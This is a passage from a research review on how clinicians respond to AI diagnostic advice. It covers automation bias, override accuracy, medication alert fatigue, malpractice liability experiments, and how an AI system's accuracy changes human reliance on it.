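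The experts first estimated all 20 percentages on their own. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with predictions from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold.

Of the 560 assisted estimates, 67 crossed the threshold in the direction of the AI's prediction. This corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right answers wrong, which is 7% of all assisted decisions. Yet the experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. An estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the threshold. If the true figure is 30%, for example, moving from 45% to 22% reduces the error from 15 points to 8 but turns a correct classification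 into a wrong one.

The 7% is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong, so the risk for an expert who was right and then saw a wrong prediction must have been higher. However, some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image. The experts never made a second unaided estimate, so the study can't establish Rosbach and colleagues' claim that these errors were unlikely to occur without the system.

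The same gap affects Rosbach and colleagues' estimate of how strongly the AI influenced the experts' answers. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has just seen. But an accurate AI prediction would also help to forecast a second unaided estimate, because both would tend to be near the truth. Moving halfway towards advice can also be sensible if the adviser is about as good as oneself. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI when its prediction was worse than their own first estimate, although they moved less.

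The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The FDA assumes in its guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and this experiment only partly supports that. The experts changed a right answer to a wrong one 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it. However, they moved further towards the AI's figure with the countdown (54%) than without it (48%), where 100% means adopting the figure completely. This difference was statistically significant.

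The wrong answers also seemed to be further off with the countdown. When a right answer became wrong, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Time pressure also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, raising their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, it raised their average error from 11.7 to 12.2 points. Rushed experts with an imperfect AI were still more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it, but practice may have contributed to this difference because everyone did the unaided round first. A countdown on each image also poorly imitates a pathologist's day, in which the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting. Earlier experiments in other fields found that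 time limits increased reliance on automation in some tasks and reduced it in others.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

Several AI-second studies report the figure missing from the pathology experiment. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an online experiment in which 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, then saw an AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The researchers had the AI give the wrong answer for 5 of the lesions.

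That produced 1,115 decisions with wrong advice, and 625 of them (56%) ended in a wrong answer. As in the primary care study, most of these errors were made before the AI gave its advice, when the dermatologists were wrong in 546 of the 1,115 cases. They had been right in the other 569, but switched to a wrong answer in 82 of them (14%). Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by 3. Accuracy rose slightly overall because correct advice was much more common.

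In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) published similar counts for seven clinical studies, including their group's earlier knee, spine and heart-tracing studies. The third column of the table below shows roughly how often clinicians change a right answer even when the AI agrees with them.

| Task | Right answers abandoned when the AI was wrong | Right answers abandoned when the AI was right | Accuracy: clinicians alone | Accuracy: AI alone | Accuracy: clinicians with AI |
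|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 9% | 1% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 14% | 0% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 10% | 9% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 15% | 2% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 15% | under 1% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 22% | 1% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 36% | 3% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

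In six of the seven studies, clinicians were far more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI contradicted it than when it agreed. This is good evidence that wrong advice changes decisions, and that it does so in a minority of the cases where it could. In the exception, the study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists gave up a right answer about as often when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, so the 10% is weak evidence that the advice influenced them. The third column is an imperfect baseline. Agreement from an AI probably makes people less likely to reconsider, so a second look without advice might produce more changes. Clinicians may also feel less sure about the cases that an AI gets wrong.

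The rates range from 9% to 36% across tasks. The bowel-lesion study had the highest rate and used a real AI tool, whereas most of the others simulated one. There are only seven studies, and they also differ in specialty, case difficulty and type of image, so it isn't possible to say why the rate was so much higher among the bowel specialists.

### Comparing wrong advice with correct advice

Some of the best-known experiments have no unaided group. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

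Radiologists, unlike the other physicians, rated the advice as lower quality when they believed it came from an AI. But labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists' scepticism did not protect them from inaccurate advice. Inaccurate advice harmed both groups' performance regardless of its supposed source. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better.

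Those percentages combine the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, and only an unaided group could separate the two. In a hypothetical example, physicians get 60% of X-rays right working alone, 80% after correct advice and 50% after wrong advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 30 points, but wrong advice accounts for only 10 of them. This problem also affects the experiment, because two of its X-rays showed abnormalities in places where readers often miss them, and many participants might have missed them without any advice. Gaube and colleagues left out an unaided group because they wanted to compare AI advice with human advice.

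Individual physicians differed widely. Among radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Each person saw only two such cases, so many physicians could have ended up in either group by chance, and these percentages can't show that some doctors are consistently gullible.

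Later research hasn't settled whether the AI label itself matters. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice. Their pathologists moved about halfway towards the AI's advice, while the dermatologists moved only about 10%. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study in which 227 radiologists gave an AI's output less weight than it deserved. These results come from different tasks rather than from the same advice under different labels, and they suggest that the task matters at least as much as the source.

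A more recent trial also compared wrong with correct advice, this time from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

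Physicians' average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free AI recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. They did worse with flawed advice even though they had been trained and didn't have to use the AI. But the physicians given flawed advice also received three fewer helpful recommendations. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it can't show whether they did worse than they would have done unaided.

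### Does experience protect?

Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from wrong advice. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

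Experience mattered here, but it is less clear why. The very experienced radiologists may have been better at resisting wrong advice, or they may have been better at reading mammograms. Even a weak reader can give the right answer when the suggestion is correct, which may explain why all three groups scored about 80% in that condition. The difference in skill would then appear only when the suggestion was wrong. In that condition, even the best group gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

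The dermatology experiment recorded first judgements, so it can separate resistance to advice from skill. Dermatologists with more years of practice trusted the AI less. They kept their right answers slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but were slightly less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right. They were more reluctant to take advice, but showed no sign of being better at telling good advice from bad. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained 1.1 percentage points from the AI and those with less gained 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were about equally accurate to begin with, at around 64%, so years of practice may have brought little extra skill at this task.

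In the pathology experiment, more experienced pathologists also moved less towards the AI's figure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the movement was 0.06 smaller for each step up in experience, which was grouped in four steps from under 5 years to over 15. This measure includes movement towards both correct and wrong predictions, so Rosbach and colleagues accept that experienced pathologists may underuse good advice.

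Less skilled clinicians have more to gain from AI. In the primary care simulation, the doctors who did worst without the assistant improved by 35 percentage points with it, while the best showed no clear change. Part of that pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers used the same unassisted consultations to identify the weakest doctors and to measure their improvement. A doctor who had merely been unlucky in those consultations would appear to benefit from the AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports a similar pattern among 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate, and the students with the lowest initial scores gained most. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. They apparently knew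 that the AI had changed their answers but could not tell whether it had helped.

Experience therefore gives partial protection at best. Experienced clinicians are harder to sway, so they avoid some of the AI's errors but also reject some of its correct advice. A hospital that relies on senior staff to catch errors would need evidence that they are better at detecting wrong advice on the task in question, and these experiments provide little such evidence.

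### Clinicians with AI, clinicians alone and AI alone

Reviews that combine many experiments can show whether the harm from wrong advice outweighs the benefit of correct advice, although they can't isolate the effect of wrong advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the tasks ranged well beyond medicine.

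On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most of the clinical experiments described here.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. When classifying bird pictures, people were right 81% of the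 time alone and 90% with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%.

All seven clinical studies fit this pattern. Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone in all seven, but they did better than the AI alone in only three (spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and bowel lesions). Those were also the only three in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

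*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, has far more data than the same team's 2024 review. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. This is close to the 2024 figure, even though that review covered mostly older kinds of AI. People with AI underperformed whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. This estimate rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. Results varied greatly between studies in both reviews, and an average across so many tasks is a poor guide to any one clinical tool.

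In two medical studies, doctors gained little or nothing from AI assistance, mainly because they made too little use of advice that was right. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with only conventional resources, yet physicians who could use the model scored only about 2 points higher. In the study of 227 radiologists, the AI outperformed 78% of them, but its assistance did not improve their average accuracy. Both groups would have done much better if they had accepted whatever the AI displayed, so overreliance on wrong advice can't explain these results.

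The reviews may apply less well to clinicians who use the same system for months. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. The human–AI combination did somewhat better in those conditions, but the evidence is tentative, and no experiment randomly assigned participants to feedback or no feedback.

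Evidence from real care with an unaided group is rare. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialist consultations had help from a chatbot called PreA and others did not. The researchers could tell the two sets of physicians' notes apart little better than by guessing, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few patients for whom the chatbot was wrong and the physician followed it.

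## When clinicians override AI advice, and how often they are right

The share of overrides that correct an error rather than cause one depends on both the clinicians' judgement and how often the AI is wrong when they disagree with it.

### Overrides in a study of ear disease

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians to diagnose photographs of 100 patients' eardrums, taken through an endoscope at a hospital in Seoul. The main task was to decide whether each eardrum had a hole, had fluid behind it, or had neither. The clinicians first worked alone. Three months later, they saw the same images in a new order, along with an AI system's diagnosis. The AI's diagnosis appeared as a label without a confidence score or an explanation, and it was right for 95 of the 100 images.

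| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) | 395 (79%) |
| Right after accepting | 48 of 50 (96%) | 152 of 157 (97%) | 179 of 188 (95%) | 379 of 395 (96%) |
| Right after overriding | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 33 of 104 (32%) |
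| Accuracy alone | 79% | 65% | 54% | 64% |
| Accuracy with AI | 90% | 94% | 87% | 90% |

Clinicians were nearly always right when they accepted the AI's diagnosis and usually wrong when they overrode it. In 90 of the 104 overrides they kept their first diagnosis, and in the other 14 they chose the one remaining option. The professors were the most accurate group without the AI but did worse than the senior residents with it, partly because they overrode it more often. When junior residents overrode the AI, they were mostly keeping a wrong diagnosis. The differences between groups are uncertain because there were only three professors.

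The AI was right in roughly nine in ten disagreements, so the low success rate of overrides doesn't mean that the clinicians were bad at spotting wrong advice. The AI was wrong about 5 images, so the 13 clinicians saw wrong advice 65 times. They disagreed with it at least 49 of those times, accepting it and ending up wrong in 16 cases and overriding it and being right in 33. The AI was therefore right in between 434 and 450 of the 499 disagreements.

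If 49 is the exact number, the clinicians overrode wrong advice 67% of the time (33 of 49) and correct advice 16% of the time (71 of 450). They were about four times as likely to override advice when it was wrong. Most of their overrides were still mistakes, because there was so much more correct advice to reject. The share of overrides that are right is

w·o / (w·o + (1 − w)·h)

where w is the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, o is the rate of overriding wrong advice and h is the rate of overriding correct advice. In the ear study w was about 0.10, which gives 32%. If the AI had been wrong in half of the disagreements and the clinicians had behaved in the same way, 81% of their overrides would have been right.

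The AI was so accurate that always accepting its answer would have made the clinicians right in at least 434 of the 499 disagreements, instead of the 412 they got right. Its errors still misled them, though. The AI contradicted a right answer in at most 46 cases, and the clinicians gave up that answer in 13 of them, or at least 28%. When the AI agreed with a right answer, they changed it only about 4% of the time, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between two readings.

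The study may exaggerate the AI's advantage. Two ear specialists labelled all the images, including those used to train the AI, and the researchers discarded any image on which the two disagreed, which removed many of the hard cases. Because the same specialists labelled the training and test images, the AI had learned to reproduce the judgement it was scored against. A professor who read an image differently was counted as wrong, and no independent test showed who was right. Everyone did the unaided round first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

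### How physicians settle a disagreement

Counts of overrides don't reveal the reasoning behind them. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novice physicians, many of them still medical students, and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For each patient, participants saw a CT scan and a table of lung measurements. They diagnosed one patient without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The advice was simulated and read either "COPD" or "NO COPD". The scan and measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so participants who checked them could discover the AI's error.

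In the main experiment, with 47 novices, 77% were right without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first reached the right diagnosis, and at least 12 of those 36 abandoned it.

From the recordings, Jussupow and colleagues worked out how a physician gets from a first impression to a decision:

1. The physician forms a first opinion from the scan and the measurements. Some novices formed theirs from the AI's advice instead, so they never noticed a conflict.
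2. The physician notices that the advice contradicts this opinion.
3. The physician compares their trust in their own ability with their trust in the system. If one is much stronger, they decide at once, without looking at the scan again.
4. If neither is much stronger, the physician goes back to the evidence.

Whether the AI's advice was correct or wrong, physicians usually reached the right diagnosis only when they re-examined the evidence for both their own answer and the AI's. Some rechecked only the findings behind their first opinion. Others looked for a way the AI could be right. One participant saw several signs of COPD, but the AI's advice was "NO COPD", so they settled on emphysema, a type of lung damage that often occurs in COPD. That diagnosis seemed to fit both the scan and the advice, but it was wrong. Another participant correctly rejected the advice after deciding that a single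 density measurement had caused the AI's mistake. The researchers had planted no such flaw, and the same reasoning could just as easily have led the participant to reject correct advice.

Physicians' confidence was a poor guide to how carefully they had decided. Those who explained the advice away rated their confidence at 3.34 on average, about the same as those who weighed both answers (3.30). Those who gave in to the AI without rechecking anything were the least confident, at 1.81, and half of them said they would have liked to ask a human expert.

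The experienced radiologists ignored contradictory advice more often than the novices did, even when the advice was correct. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, though 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference. Participants were more likely to ignore the AI when its advice appeared after the other information, which supports the concern that showing AI advice second makes people defend their first answer.

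Checking the advice was unusually useful in this experiment, because half of the advice was wrong (participants had heard that the system was 90% accurate) and the other data always revealed the error. The doctor in the sepsis example has no such data to check the model's prediction against.

### The paradox of contradictory advice

Physicians who dismiss contradictory advice lose most of what an accurate AI could offer them. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by contradicting them, but that physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it could lead them to the right answer. They conclude that algorithms must not only make accurate recommendations but also change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong.

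The claim that a better algorithm must contradict physicians is almost true by definition. If the physician and the AI give the same diagnosis, accepting the advice changes nothing, so any gain in accuracy has to come from disagreements. In the ear study, clinicians corrected 384 of their first-round errors, and in 379 of those cases they switched to the AI's answer. Agreement can still have other effects, and in the COPD experiments it made physicians more confident. Contradicting physicians does not show that an algorithm is better, because a bad algorithm contradicts them too.

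Physicians can sometimes use information that conflicts with their own judgment, although contradiction is clearly an obstacle in some tasks. In the ear study, clinicians accepted 79% of the advice that contradicted them, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to correct advice only 34% of the time. A general inability to use conflicting information wouldn't produce such different results.

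When an algorithm and a physician disagree, the algorithm's output doesn't show which of them is wrong. A display that makes the advice more persuasive will also persuade physicians when the AI is wrong. Marwaha and colleagues suggest structured protocols for how physicians and algorithms interact. These would be more useful than persuasion if they led physicians to re-examine both answers, as the successful participants in the COPD experiments did.

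### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Ethicists have proposed general rules for settling these disagreements. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, apply three of them to an invented case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced doctor would prefer to monitor the patient without drugs, partly because the patient is worried about bleeding. Clinical guidelines don't settle the question.

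Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor has a duty to follow an AI system that knows more than the doctor does, although they worry that this would undermine patient-centred care. Grote and Berens consider deferring to the AI reasonable even when it and the doctor are equally confident, since the algorithm has probably learned from several experts' opinions. Pozzi and colleagues object that high accuracy across many patients doesn't make a system an authority on an individual patient. The doctor can see how stable the patient is and has heard the patient's fears, which may not be in the AI's data. The doctor must also be able to explain the decision to the patient.

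Laws and professional guidelines, including the EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, mostly protect the clinician's right to overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues complain that these documents establish who has the final say but not when to use it, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms could discard reliable advice. They found little research on patients harmed in this way, and their example is a rollercoaster crash that seriously injured five people after theme park staff overrode a computerised safety system.

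Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second doctor's opinion whenever an AI contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and an AI can't. But waiting for the second opinion could be dangerous for a patient with a clot in the lung, and the second doctor might recommend a treatment that neither the first doctor nor the AI chose. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

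The ear study gives a rough idea of how these rules would perform when there is a single right answer. In the 499 disagreements, clinicians who always deferred to the AI would have been right at least 434 times, and clinicians who always kept their first diagnosis would have been right at most 46 times. The rule of disagreement would have required a second opinion on 38% of all readings. A professor's opinion would often have been less reliable than the AI's, since professors working alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 95%. A less accurate AI would change this ranking. The rules can't be compared this way for the patient with the clot, because there is no known right answer.

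Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard rule and want doctors to work out why they and the AI disagree. The cause may be different evidence, different weighting of the same evidence, or different values. In the invented case, the doctor might then choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise. This is good advice for treatment decisions that trade one risk against another. It is riskier for diagnosis, where a compromise can simply be wrong, as it was for the participant who chose emphysema. It also gives a doctor who has only two minutes very little guidance.

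### Medication alerts

Prescribing software has generated far more overrides than diagnostic AI. It displays an alert when, for example, a new prescription may interact with another medicine or the patient has a recorded allergy. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than learned models. Clinicians override them so often that researchers worry about patient safety. The override rate alone can't show whether prescribers are careless or the alerts are useless, so *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how common overrides were, the reasons for them, and whether they were appropriate.

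Clinicians at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, so clinicians would have found it almost impossible to consider each one carefully. Reviewers examined a sample of 307 alerts and judged some of the overrides inappropriate, most often when the alert concerned a drug allergy.

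Many alerts aren't worth following. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that reviewers checked the medical records behind 382 alerts and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who overrode every alert in that sample would have been right about 93% of the time, but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. In the ear study, by contrast, accepting everything would have been right about nine times in ten. The researchers deliberately picked 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher elsewhere.

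Clinicians sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision, not because they disagree with the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 60%. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The override count doesn't show what they eventually did.

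Override rates also vary with the setting and the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but 52% in family and internal medicine and 4% in emergency care. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before and only 4% of the alerts for other patients. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. The alerts could have taken that history into account, although it does not guarantee that the drug is safe for the patient.

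Overriding can also become a habit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, defines alert fatigue as a rise in override rates together with a shift from deliberate to automatic responses. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and busier shifts could explain both findings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that habitual overriding leads clinicians to miss the true alerts among the false ones. Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for serious overrides, and using machine learning to suppress alerts the prescriber is likely to ignore. Suppression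 could hide important alerts if the prescriber has been ignoring those too.

High override rates for medication alerts are therefore weak evidence about how clinicians treat AI diagnoses, but better evidence about how they treat warnings. People learn to dismiss warnings that are usually irrelevant, and they could learn to dismiss cues that an AI may be wrong in the same way.

### Liability for overriding

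Doctors who consider overriding an AI may also worry about being sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock jurors judge radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI found. The finding comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one for missing a brain bleed and one for missing an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had helped, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

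In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third once they learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors also ruled against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI when they knew its error rates.

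These cases include only overrides in which the AI was right and the patient came to harm. A radiologist who correctly ignores a false alarm is unlikely to face a lawsuit, so the legal risk pushes doctors towards accepting an AI's positive findings, including false ones. Bernstein fears that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

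Radiologists may reduce their legal risk by reading a scan twice. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it twice. Many radiologists don't have time for a second reading, and the experiment didn't test whether it catches more bleeds.

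Mock jurors' judgments also depend on whether the AI's advice matched standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 US adults, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had either accepted or overridden the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

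| Dose the patient received | What the doctor did with the AI's advice | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overrode it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Accepted it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Overrode it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All three groups rated doctors who gave the same dose as less reasonable when they had overridden the AI than when they had accepted its advice, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. Every group gave its lowest rating to doctors who overrode a recommendation of standard care, since they had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants judged accepting and overriding about equally reasonable. The German physicians' ratings matter because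 German courts give great weight to court-appointed medical experts.

The doctor in the sepsis example is in a similar position to one whose AI recommends a non-standard dose, because treating the patient as low-risk would depart from NICE's guideline for a NEWS2 score of 7. If these results carry over from chemotherapy to sepsis, the doctor would run about the same legal risk by following the guideline as by following the AI. But the experiments kept the harm to the patient the same in every version, so they can't show which choice is more likely to lead to harm and a lawsuit.

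## How the AI's correctness rate changes reliance

As the ear study illustrated, the AI correctness rate, p, affects how often clinicians are right to override the AI. It may also change their behaviour. They may rely less on a system after seeing it fail, or stop checking one that rarely fails. The first effect follows from arithmetic, but the effects on behaviour are harder to establish because few experiments with clinicians have varied p.

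### The same behaviour with a better or worse AI

Suppose a hospital compares two interfaces. With the plain interface, clinicians accept 95% of correct advice and override 30% of wrong advice. With the cautious interface, they must review the evidence before accepting any advice, and they accept 80% of correct advice and override 70% of wrong advice. The table applies the formula for appropriate reliance to 1,000 patients.

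| | Plain interface | Cautious interface |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right for 900 patients (p = 0.9)** | | |
| Correct advice accepted | 855 | 720 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 30 | 70 |
| Total | **885** | **790** |
| **AI right for 400 patients (p = 0.4)** | | |
| Correct advice accepted | 380 | 320 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 180 | 420 |
| Total | **560** | **740** |

The plain interface is better with the accurate AI and worse with the inaccurate one, although clinicians accept and override advice at the same rates in both halves of the table. Compared with the plain interface, the cautious one gains 40 percentage points on wrong advice and loses 15 on correct advice, so the two perform equally well when the AI's correctness rate, p, is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. A trial with an AI that is wrong half the time could therefore favour the interface that would do worse with the hospital's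 real system.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gained 3 points from correct AI advice and lost 7 from wrong advice. If they had responded the same way to a less accurate AI, it would have stopped helping them when its correctness rate fell to p = 0.70. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability falls below 70–75%. Neither figure is a general safety threshold, because the break-even point depends on how accurate people are without help.

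### Learning from the AI's errors

People rely less on a system they have seen fail, but they may not adjust as much as its record warrants. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

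Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would break even at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have doubted they could. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

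In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants who learned the outcome of each task came to trust a generally accurate AI more. But when trusting it had led to a bad outcome, they trusted it less on the next task and also performed worse.

A run of correct advice can lead people to trust an AI too much. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. After a round in which every AI prediction was accurate, participants relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was later wrong.

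In their own experiment, Kokje and colleagues changed only what 94 participants were told about the AI's accuracy, while its real accuracy stayed at about 93%. When the screen gave the accuracy as 70% instead of 95%, participants did slightly worse on face pairs the AI got right, but its wrong predictions harmed their performance less. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The participants were recruited from German universities and were not clinicians. In this research, "mismatch" means two different faces, not a conflict between an AI and a clinical rule.

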